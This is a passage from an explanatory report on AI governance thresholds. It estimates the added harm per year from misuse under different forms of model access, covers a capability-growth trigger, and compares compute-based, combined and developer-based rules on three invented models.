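Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online. This figure is then adjusted for other forms of access.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
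| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk, although the law applies it to a single incident, not a year. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut it to about 1.5% of its level with open online access. An auditor could try to check that by measuring how often criminals pass the vetting or get around the filters.

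The dollar figures are much less certain than they look. The authors chose most of the inputs themselves and call them illustrative. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. The 60% success rate comes from the simulated network. Multiplying the estimated chances for each step of an attack gives 8.4% instead, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing and other simple crimes that don't depend on the test result. The test score therefore changes the total by only about a quarter, far less than the form of access, which changes it by a factor of hundreds.

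For AI research, Anterola and colleagues would base the trigger on the rate of progress instead of an estimate of harm. Stronger safeguards would apply when a company's models improve five times as fast as their earlier trend for at least three months. On Anthropic's capability index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. That is 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. At least over those few months, the speedup was below the fivefold threshold but above the doubling in Anthropic's own policy. The proposed trigger doesn't rely on compute, but it makes the tier depend on another single number.

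### Three models under three rules

The three models below are invented. The largest training run so far is assumed to have used 10^27 FLOP. The relative rule flags models trained with at least a tenth of that compute. The combined rule flags a model if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, if its general capability score is within five points of the best score, or if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP and used mainly biological sequences. The developer rule covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

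| | Large general model | Efficient general model | Small biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^22 |
| General capability | Among the best | Among the best | Too specialised to score |
| Developer's research spending | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | $20 million |
| Relative rule | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| Combined rule | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Flagged before training |
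| Developer rule | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |

All three rules flag the large model, so the efficient model is more useful for choosing between them. The developer rule flags the efficient model only because a large company made it, and would miss the same model from a start-up. The combined rule flags it whoever made it, but only after someone has measured its capability.

Only the combined rule flags the biology model, using a very low threshold that would also flag many harmless models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for such tools, which need about 100 times less compute than general models and depend more on the quality of their data. Officials may also find it hard to check how much of the training data was biological.

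Flagging is useful only if an assessment can follow. Evaluators could run the hacking test on both general models and use the results to decide on safeguards. They have no comparable test for the biology model, so its developer might have to keep the weights private for as long as experts disagree about the danger. Heim and Koessler's condition that developers can drop unnecessary precautions is hardest to meet for that model, because no accepted test could show that they are unnecessary.
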